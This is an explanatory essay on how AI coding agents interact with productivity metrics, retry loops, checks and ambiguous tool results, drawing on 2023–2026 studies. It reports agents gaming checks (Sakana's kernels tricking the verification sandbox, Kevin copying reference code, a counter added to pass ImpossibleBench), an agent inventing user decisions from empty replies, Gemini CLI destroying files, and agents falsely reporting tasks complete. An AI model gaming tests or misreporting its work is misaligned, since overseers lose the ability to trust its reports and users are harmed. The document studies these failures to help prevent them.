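Software teams often count merged pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes that have been accepted into a project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that made this count a target. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within twelve months.

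He et al. analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own metric, rose by a factor of 2.31.

AI may not have caused all of this increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use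 it, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

A target like this gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, but He and colleagues found no sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The increase also followed each developer's adoption of AI, rather than starting for everyone when the company announced the target. This is good evidence that developers weren't just inflating the count, but He and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how valuable the additional code was. Some of the extra bug fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code.

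The merge rate stayed "essentially flat", and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. At the same time, the company's code review process changed considerably.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

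If these shares apply to the same months as the output figures, pull requests that no other person reviewed rose from about 2 to 14 per developer per month. That rise would account for about half of the total increase (own calculation). Pull requests with a written human comment would have risen only from about 8 to 9.

The stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because reviewers may have been applying a lower standard. Reverts are better evidence, since they happen after the merge. But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change, and fewer people were looking at the code. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

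It isn't clear how typical this shift is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

### From code written to software used

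A merged change is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI tools through to published software, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with developers who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a less reliable comparison group because some of them might have been using AI privately.

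With the most advanced tools, developers' commits (recorded sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they contributed to rose by 50%, and the number of software releases rose by 30%.

The 180% figure includes agents that work without supervision, but the 30% figure doesn't. Demirer and colleagues didn't estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't publish a release themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, so most of the gap remains.

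Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. AI can speed up writing the code, but it can't be released until people finish that work. The other commits weren't necessarily failures, since one release can contain more improvements than before. The estimate also leaves out developers with no releases in the weeks before they adopted AI, so it misses people who published software for the first time with AI's help.

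The main doubt about the commit figures is that developers may adopt a new tool just before a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tested this with two products that don't use AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other was followed by a 23% increase, far below the figures for AI agents. The data cover only public projects, so the results may not apply to companies' private software.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the additional software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the increase began in 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in Apple's App Store, Google Play or the Chrome Web Store. The share of new iPhone apps that received fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from 79% to 86%.

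The new apps may be worse, or people may have too little time to discover and try them. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. This part of the study also has no comparison group, and ratings and downloads are only proxies for how useful an app is.

### When a total tracks results

Firms still have good reasons to use totals. They can calculate them every day from existing records, at almost no cost, and compare teams or months. The study by He and colleagues could cover more than two years of work at one company only because the company had kept such records, and nobody could have assessed 196,212 pull requests by hand. A sudden drop in a resolution rate can also reveal a fault within hours.

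A total can be useful even if it includes failures, as long as their share stays about the same. Let *C* be the number of counted successes and *q* the share of them that are false. The number of real successes is then:

*T* = (1 − *q*) × *C*

For the refund firm, *C* is 910 and *q* is 6.6%, which gives 850 refunds paid. If *q* stays at 6.6%, a 10% rise in the count means 10% more refunds paid. But *q* can rise along with the count, as it did with the firm's second agent, which reported 990 refunds and paid 840.

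A different mix of requests or a weaker review can also change *q*, so the firm has to keep checking the true outcome of some cases. Late corrections make recent figures look better than older ones. If customers take two weeks to notice a missing refund, this week's resolution rate still counts nearly all such failures as resolved.

### How a target changes what is measured

Goodhart's law also applies to resolutions as Intercom defines them. Suppose a customer with two recent orders writes, "Please refund my order." One version of an agent asks which order the customer means, and if the customer doesn't reply, the conversation counts as abandoned. Another version guesses, refunds the wrong order and says the refund is done. If the customer then leaves, the conversation counts as resolved. A firm that chooses the version with the higher resolution rate may choose the one that guesses.

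A firm can also raise its resolution rate without helping the agent solve more problems, either by making it harder for users to ask for a person or by giving the agent only easy requests.

At the company He and colleagues studied, the count of merged pull requests changed in meaning even though developers apparently didn't manipulate it. In early 2025, a merged pull request had usually passed a human review, but by April 2026 nearly a third of pull requests received none. The target may not have caused this change, because AI had roughly doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer and the company might have automated reviews for that reason alone. The target applied to everyone from the same date, so the study had no comparison group.

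They recommend that companies also set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. Reviewers could meet a target for the number alone without reading much, since about half of the company's pull requests already had a human approval without a comment.

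## Retrying and selecting until a check passes

Having an agent retry a task until its work passes can put pressure on a test or judge model within minutes, similar to the pressure a target puts on a metric over months. In the usual loop, the agent attempts the task and a check accepts or rejects the result. If the check rejects it, the software around the agent starts another attempt, until one passes or the attempts run out.

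Retrying until a check passes can only help if the check is perfect, in the sense that it never accepts a wrong result. With an imperfect check, the agent may follow a rejected wrong result with another wrong result that the check accepts, which ends the loop. The loop therefore selects for both right answers and wrong answers that the check can't detect.

### The share of accepted results that are right

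Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right and *q* the false-pass rate, the share of wrong results that the check accepts. Assume that the attempts are independent, that *p* and *q* stay the same, and that right results always pass. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability *p*, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. The share of accepted results that are right is:

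*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If three attempts fail, the fourth has the same *p* and *q* as the first, so a pass on the fourth is as trustworthy as a pass on the first. More attempts only raise the chance that at least one passes, which for *n* attempts is 1 − [(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 tasks when the check accepts a tenth of wrong results (*q* = 0.1).

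| Chance of a right attempt | Attempts allowed | Accepted | Right | Wrong | Share of accepted results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 280 | 200 | 80 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 963 | 688 | 275 | 71% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 118 | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| 0.02 | 10 | 715 | 121 | 594 | 17% |

On the easier tasks, ten attempts raise the reported success rate from 28% to 96%. The retries are useful because real success also rises, from 20% to 69%, but they also more than triple the number of wrong results that someone may rely on. The firm reports success on 72% of the harder tasks but has correct results for 12%.

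A better check can make a workflow look worse because fewer results pass. If the check accepted only 1% of wrong results, ten attempts at the harder tasks would produce 261 accepted results instead of 715, but 175 of the 261 would be right, compared with 121 of the 715.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that retries can't overcome a faulty check. This undermines developers' earlier hope that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by trying many times. In the easier case above, only 71% of the weaker model's accepted answers are right, however often it tries, so a model that is right on 75% of its first attempts still beats it.

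Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to see which of those were correct. Several weaker models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so the accuracy that retrying can reach depends on the tests as well as the model.

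### When another attempt is worth it

Whether to retry depends on how much harm a wrong accepted result does. Suppose a right result has a value of 1, a wrong accepted result does harm *c*, and computing is free. Another attempt then adds, on average, *p* in value and (1 − *p*)*qc* in harm, so it is worthwhile only if *c* is less than *p* / ((1 − *p*)*q*). That limit is 2.5 for the easier tasks in the table and about 0.2 for the harder ones. If *p* and *q* stay constant, a firm should either keep retrying until a result passes or not start at all.

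Real tasks differ in difficulty, however, which makes late passes less reliable than early ones. Suppose half of a firm's tasks are of the easier kind and half are of the harder kind. Then 55% of the results that pass on the first attempt are right. By the tenth attempt, most of the easier tasks have passed and left the loop, so even though the check is the same, only 32% of the results that pass on that attempt are right.

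Stroebl and colleagues measured the consequence by giving each model up to 200 attempts per HumanEval task. When accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. When the relative harm was large enough, it was best not to attempt the tasks. The best limit was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, especially when the relative harm was small, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Their tasks were also short and had human-written tests, so a limit of five isn't a rule for long agent runs.

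Later work found the same decline in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experts re-examined solutions that an automatic checker had passed. They rejected 28% on problems where a pass first appeared within two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language models used as judges found errors in far fewer solutions, at most 24% even in the hardest group. A developer who audited late passes with a judge model could therefore miss most of the faulty solutions.

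The number of attempts a result needed is easy to record, but it disappears if the final report says only that the tests passed.

### Attempts that fail together

Retries also help less than the formula for independent attempts predicts, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports on a small Llama 3 model that succeeded in 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It solved only 61%, because it almost never succeeded on 44 of the problems.

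Retrying with a different model may not help much either. On the same problems, the success rates of the Llama model and a model from Google's Gemma family had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two would have added 5 percentage points if their failures had been independent, but it added only 1.6.

The false-pass rate varies between models. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are presumably closer to a correct solution and so harder to catch. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they mainly compared the share of *accepted* programs that were wrong, which was lower for stronger models. Both findings can be true. If Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, then by the formula 88% of Vicuna-7B's accepted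 programs would be right, and 97% of GPT-4o's. A firm that upgrades its agent should still measure *q* again, because the old figure may be far too low.

Developers can also repeat the check instead of the attempt, such as by taking a majority vote of several judge models. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using nine judge calls instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53% and barely changed the final success rate. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes differed more, and using nine calls raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points.

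A more detailed check can raise accuracy more than extra votes. In *FineVerify* (2026), a model checked search agents' candidate answers against evidence, one sub-question at a time. Accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70% with the best of 16. Choosing the most frequent answer barely helped, because many wrong answers were plausible. This is consistent with the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues describe, since a check that accepts fewer wrong answers raises it.

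A strict check can also reject correct results. Iyengar used a judge model to filter an agent's patches for SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the filter lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again after the judge rejected a correct patch. The best policy was to use no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

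### When the agent learns from the check

In most coding loops, the agent sees why an attempt failed, so each attempt depends on the one before. An error message can point to a real bug, which raises *p*, the chance that an attempt is right. It can also reveal what the check looks for, which raises *q*, the chance that a wrong attempt passes. In ImpossibleBench, for example, an agent added a counter that changed its function's answer on the second call. Suppose feedback raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.4 and *q* from 0.1 to 0.5. Each attempt is now twice as likely to be right, but the share of accepted results that are right falls from 71% to 57%.

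Sakana AI, an AI research company, encountered this problem publicly in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. It improved them by evolutionary search, which produces many variants, keeps the best and derives new variants from them. According to *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025), Sakana claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

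Outside readers tested the kernels and couldn't confirm the speed-ups. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. In its correction of 22 February, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces, Sakana thanked readers for identifying the problem and acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana concluded that this kind of search is powerful "but can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

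Evolutionary search is especially vulnerable because it ranks results by score as well as checking them. A kernel that skips some of the work can be very fast, so it may beat every kernel that does all of it and become the parent of the next variants. One such kernel among thousands can then take over the search. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, pointed out a sign that Sakana's speed-ups were false. Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which he said should have made the team "stop and think".

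Choosing the highest-scoring answer can work well. Iyengar combined many imperfect checks into one score and compared choosing by that score with choosing by judges. The highest-scoring answer was right on 86–93% of the mathematics problems, against about 81% with the judges. On GPQA it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than with a single judge call. Success depends on whether the top-scoring answers are right, which a good average score doesn't guarantee.

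Other developers of kernel-writing models have had to protect their checks. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model whose share of correct kernels rose from 56% to 82% with training over several rounds of feedback. The model also found ways to trick the evaluation, such as copying the reference program instead of writing a kernel, so its developers added strict rules to prevent this. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* calls such cheating a central failure of agents that optimise code in a loop, and studies it by evaluating their code on tasks the agents couldn't access.

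### Asking the model to check itself

Without a test, a developer can ask the model to review its answer and correct any mistakes. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no tool results, human comments or other outside feedback. The model then acts as its own check, and nothing prevents it from replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

Early studies reported large gains from self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which amounts to a retry loop with a perfect check. With such a check, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two.

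The GPT-4 test used only 200 questions, so the first drop in accuracy amounts to eight answers. But accuracy also fell for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, in some cases by much more. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge their own reasoning. They also argued that methods should be compared using equal amounts of computation. In a related experiment, three copies of a model debated their answers and reached 83% accuracy using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

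Repeating the review doesn't necessarily solve this. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that performance stabilizes over repeated rounds as the model becomes less uncertain. That stability doesn't prove the answer is right, because the model has received no new evidence. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models. The length need not cause the errors, because harder questions may lead to both.

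More recent models do benefit from self-correction on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models from four developers and found the largest gains on SAT problems, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula.

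| Model | SAT: before | SAT: after | Multiple-choice reasoning: before | Multiple-choice reasoning: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 39.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

The net changes on the reasoning questions were small because corrections and new errors largely offset each other. Haiku 4.5 corrected its answer on 12.75% of the questions but changed a right answer to a wrong one on 13.25%. On SAT, no model made a right answer wrong more than 2.1% of the time. Stav and colleagues also found that self-correction helped more on types of reasoning question whose answers were easier to verify, although they used language models to rate how verifiable each type was.

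The 2023 finding is therefore too broad for current models, but its explanation still fits. Self-correction works best where the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Stav and colleagues didn't compare a second look with other ways to use the same amount of computing, such as a majority vote, so the objection about computing use also stands. They also didn't test code writing, where an agent can usually get outside feedback by running the program.

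### A compiler built in a loop

A project at Anthropic in February 2026 shows how much agents working in a loop can do with good outside feedback, and how much work it takes to provide that feedback. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Whenever an agent's session ended, a script started a new one with instructions to keep going until the work was perfect. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system's kernel for three types of processor.

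Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He writes that the check must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He collected existing compiler test suites and wrote new tests for the mistakes he saw the agents make. Late in the project, new features frequently broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic tests to block changes that broke working code.

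The Linux kernel required a different check. Compiling it is one enormous task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the selected files. If it failed, the program could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Different agents could then work on different bugs. Some files failed only in combination with others, so finding the pairs responsible took a further search.

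Few workflows have anything like GCC to compare against. Compilers also have large test suites that people developed long before the agents started, so the agents' misunderstandings couldn't shape those tests. Carlini didn't repeat the project with weaker tests, so the project doesn't show how much the stronger tests contributed. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed by the code.

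The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites but still couldn't replace an ordinary one. It failed to build some projects, and it produced less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations turned off. Fixing these faults often broke something else. Carlini warns that people who let agents work unsupervised can easily assume the work is finished when the tests pass, although it rarely is.

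A test that only checked whether Linux started would pass despite a gap in the agents' compiler. To start on x86 processors, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code that must fit within 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version was over 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating.

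## Tool results that are missing or ambiguous

Test results and error messages can guide an agent only if they reach it and describe what happened. A tool call that is supposed to change something, such as a payment or a file, can end in three ways: the change took effect, it didn't, or the agent can't tell. Many tools report only success or failure, so they often report an unknown outcome as one or the other. Some agents conceal errors that a tool has clearly reported, but an ambiguous result can lead even an honest agent to give a false report.

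### Where the doubt comes from

| What the agent receives | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| No reply within the time limit (a timeout) | The request got lost, the tool finished but its reply got lost, or the tool is still working |
| An empty reply | There was nothing to report, or the tool failed |
| A success code for several commands | The last command worked, but an earlier one may have failed |
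| "Request accepted" | The request is in a queue and may still fail |
| An error during a batch of changes | Some of the changes took effect |
| A server error | The server did nothing, or it made the change and then crashed |

The success code in the third row is easy to misread. When a command ends, it returns a number called an exit code, which is normally 0 for success. If an agent runs several commands on one line, it usually receives only the exit code of the last one. In this invented example, the backup can fail and the agent still receives a 0:

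```
python back_up_refunds.py; echo "Backup finished"
```

The second command only prints a message, which it does whether or not there is a backup.

### A payment that times out

Suppose the refund firm's agent asks a bank to pay a customer $90 and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The agent can't tell whether the bank never received the request, made the payment but lost the reply, or is still processing the request. The table shows how many payments the customer would receive, assuming any second request goes through.

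| What the agent does | Request lost | Reply lost | Payment still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends the request again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Looks for the payment and sends the request again if there is none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sends the request again with the same idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Looking for the payment before retrying is a read-back, which means checking the state of the environment after an action. This works if the first request has either failed or finished. If the payment is still in progress, the agent finds nothing, sends a second request, and both payments go through.

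*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking can't remove this risk unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose an agent always replaces a lost payment within ten minutes by sending a second request. If the first request is still in progress and takes effect after eleven minutes, every check in the first ten minutes looks the same as it would for a lost request, so the agent sends the second request and the customer gets two payments. If the bank guarantees a maximum processing time, the agent can wait until that time has passed and the records are up to date, then check, but few services document such a limit.

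An idempotency key is an identifier that makes a repeated request harmless. The agent attaches it to the first payment request, and the bank stores it with the outcome. If the agent sends another request with the same key, the bank returns the stored outcome instead of paying again. This works only if the bank supports these keys and the agent retries with the same key before the key expires. Some actions, such as setting a ticket's status to "resolved", need no key because repeating them changes nothing.

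### How often agents repeat an action

Li tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, software releases and similar work, deliberately introduced faults, and compared each agent's actions with a complete record of the changes. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate action, excluding GPT-4.1, which didn't complete all the tests.

| Fault | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
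|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action took effect, but the server returned an error | 8% | 47% |
| The action took effect 90 seconds after the request | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The stronger models usually checked whether an action had gone through before retrying it. This almost eliminated duplicates when only the reply was missing, but it did not work when the action was still in progress. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, produced no duplicates after lost replies but duplicated 68% of delayed actions.

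A double delivery produces no error, so only a key on the first request can prevent the duplicate. The duplicate rate was 74% or 75% for all eight models, which suggests that it mainly reflects how few of the simulated services accepted keys. In an experiment with four models, Li added a key option to every action that needed one. Agents used it in 98% of the runs with faults, and duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for delayed actions and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry.

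A read-back can also give an agent false confidence. The stronger models duplicated 28–31% of actions without keys when they could check the result, but only 13% when the service offered no way to check. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could always find out what had happened. A real operator may not be able to.

Many programs resend a timed-out request automatically, before any error reaches the model. With such retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

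The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate in the main experiment. After a double delivery, it had no sign of a problem. Li introduced a fault in these runs, so the figures don't show how often agents pay twice in ordinary use. Li also instructed agents to perform every action exactly once. Without that instruction, the rate of duplicates for delayed actions rose from 58% to 71% in a test of six models.

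### Sixteen empty replies

An empty reply can be as misleading as a timeout. In the most detailed example in Transluce's study of coding sessions, a user started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to interview them about a software project and write their answers to a file that other agents would treat as final.

The agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken. Each of the sixteen calls returned a line stating that the user had answered, but no answer. After each call, the agent attributed a specific choice to the user in its reasoning, such as keeping the existing footer. It then saved these choices as the user's decisions and presented a summary with about a dozen of them. The user replied that they were confused, because nobody had asked them any questions. The agent acknowledged only after this reply that it had made the decisions itself.

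The tool's message was part of the problem, because it reported a failed interview as a finished one. But the message contained no information about what the user wanted, so the agent had no basis for any of the choices. The agent could have asked the questions again in an ordinary message. The user noticed in time to undo the change, and Transluce considered the consequences minor.

### A folder that didn't exist

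In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, had destroyed his files. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* summarises the case. A report in the AI Incident Database describes how it began:

1. Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder.
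2. The agent correctly pointed out that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
3. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed.
4. The agent ran a series of move commands, which overwrote all but one of the files.
5. The agent tried to reverse the changes but couldn't recover the files.

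A move command can destroy files if the destination folder doesn't exist. The computer may give the first file the folder's name, and each further file moved to that name can then replace the one before it.

It is less clear what the agent saw when the first command failed. Gupta, writing as anuraag2601 in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, quotes the agent's later explanation that the command "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful. This is the agent's unconfirmed guess. The AI Incident Database links to what Gupta presented as the full log, but lists only one report of the incident. Whether the tool hid the error or the agent overlooked it, listing the folders before moving anything would have revealed the problem, whereas checking afterwards would have been too late.

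### Results from a killed process

An agent can also lose track of an outcome when its history becomes too long for the model to process at once. The software then summarizes the history, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from the summary. A result that was uncertain in the full history may appear in the summary as a fact.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes such a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A script was supposed to send a series of queries to an outside service and save the answers to a file. The first two answers appeared on the screen before the system stopped the script for taking too long. Its exit code was 143, which indicates that something outside the script ended it. The summary recorded the two queries as completed and omitted the interruption. A new session with a different Claude model accepted this, as did a separate Claude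 chat in which the author mentioned the results. When the author opened the file, it contained no successful answers.

The evidence is limited to one incident, reported by the affected user, and three looser examples from the same two days. In one of these examples, the agent reported that a database was working because the agent had seen no error, but the database had not synchronised properly for twenty days. None of the three examples, as described, involves a killed process or an incorrect summary. The paper calls the failure reproducible and gives instructions for reproducing it, but reports no repetitions.

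The paper does not explain why the file contained eleven failed queries if the system stopped the script before it could save anything. The entries may have come from another run. The paper's claim that the summary "fabricated" results is too strong, since the two answers had appeared on the screen. The summary wrongly presented them as the results of a completed step.

Larger studies suggest that summaries are wrong more often about what to do next than about recorded results. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 26,881 summary entries from AppWorld runs that used a different compaction tool. For at most 17.9% of entries, an automatic classifier found no source in either the tool results or the previous summary. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers and 67.7% for tasks still to do. These entries aren't necessarily false, because a correct restatement of the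 user's request also counts as unsupported.

Min and Chen then traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent had followed a specific summary entry. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the tool results, 3 contradicted a result and 4 were supported. In one task, a friend had asked for certain film titles, but the instruction in the summary was to send "the" list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes. *Slipstream* (2026) gives a similar example in which a summary turned an instruction to leave one file unchanged into an order to remove a function everywhere.

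Some of the 29 agents might have made the same mistake without a summary. In a separate test with the same model, success fell from 84.1% with the full history to 76.8% with summaries, so compaction seems to cause some failures. But neither study measured how often a summary presents an interrupted command as a confirmed result.

### Completion without checking that the result was saved

*DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that spanned phones, computers and simulated smart homes, such as finding a time in a phone's calendar and saving it to a file on a computer. None of the five agent systems completed more than 12.5% of the tasks. In 58.3% of the failed runs, the agent declared the task complete although the final state was wrong. In the rest, it ran out of steps or time.

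Some false completion claims occurred because agents clicked "save" or "send" and reported the task as done without checking that the file or message existed. This was the main problem in 19.7% of GPT-5.5's false completion claims, the highest share among the five systems, and in about 15% of all its failed runs (own calculation). Li and colleagues assigned only one main cause to each run, so these figures don't include every run in which the agent skipped the check.

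In a more common failure, which accounted for 45.1% of the false completion claims across all five systems, the result existed but had the wrong content or settings. Agents often checked only that a file existed or that a command had returned success. Reading the result back helps with these failures only if the agent also compares it with the user's request.

### Choosing a safe next step

If a read-back can't settle what happened, the agent still has to decide whether to wait, check again, retry or ask a person. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, developed software that makes this decision by keeping a list of every state that is still possible. After each action, it updates the list:

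*B*<sub>t+1</sub> = { *f*(*s*, *a*<sub>t</sub>) : *s* ∈ *B*<sub>t</sub>, obs(*s*, *a*<sub>t</sub>) = *o*<sub>t+1</sub> }

Here *B*<sub>t</sub> is the set of possible states, *a*<sub>t</sub> is the action and *o*<sub>t+1</sub> is the response the agent received. The function obs gives the response the action would produce in state *s*, and *f* gives the resulting state. The software drops every state that would have produced a different response.

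For the $90 payment, the list starts with three possibilities: the request got lost, the payment went through, or it is still in progress. If an up-to-date account record shows no payment, the agent can rule out the second. A safety check then blocks a retry without a key, because the customer would receive two payments if the first one is still in progress. The check blocks any action that could do harm under any remaining possibility, however unlikely. If the bank guarantees a decision within two minutes, the agent can wait and check again. If there is still no payment, the request must have got lost and a retry is safe. Without such a guarantee or a valid key, the agent may have to hand the case to a person.

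A planner chooses among the permitted actions by comparing what could happen up to six steps ahead. The software certifies a task as complete only if the goal is met in every remaining state and will still be met after all pending requests take effect.

Zhu and colleagues first tested the planner without a language model on 37 simulated cases. It completed 28 with a certificate, but so did three simpler methods that used the same safety check. The planner saved a few units of simulated fees but needed about 70 times as much computing time to choose its actions.

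Two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, then received the planner's advice on 29 of the cases. In the comparison condition, they had the same evidence and safety check but no advice.

| | Evidence only | Evidence and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Certified completions | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
| Goal actually met by the deadline | 15 of 58 | 33 of 58 |
| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
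| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

The difference in certified completions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0078), and neither model completed a case without the advice that it failed to complete with it. False claims are counted per proposal, so one run can include several. Both models proposed many unsafe actions, so the safety check is essential even with advice.

The experiment doesn't show that the models needed a planner. Simple rules had completed just as many cases in the first test, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether advice from those rules would have helped the models as much. They had also used the same types of task to develop the system.

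The main obstacle to practical use is that the software relies on a complete list of possible states. It received this list in advance, including how every future attempt could turn out, and only had to work out which possibility was real. A firm that uses an outside payment service rarely has such a list. If the list omits a possibility, such as a payment that takes effect a day later, the software can approve a harmful retry or certify an unfinished task as complete.

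## Errors found late and passed on

An agent that reports an unpaid refund as paid causes little harm if someone notices the same day. The harm grows the longer the error goes unnoticed, because the agent keeps making the same mistake, other people and programs act on its reports, and some consequences become hard to reverse.

### Thirty days of unpaid refunds

Each day, the hypothetical refund firm's agent reports another 60 unpaid refunds as done. If the firm discovers this after 30 days and has corrected none of them, 1,800 customers are still waiting for their money. With *r* hidden failures a day and a delay of *D* days, the number of affected customers is *r* × *D*. Their waits range from a few hours to *D* days and average about *D* / 2, so their combined waiting time is about *r* × *D*² / 2 days.

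| Detection delay | Unpaid customers | Combined waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60 | 30 days |
| 7 days | 420 | 1,470 days |
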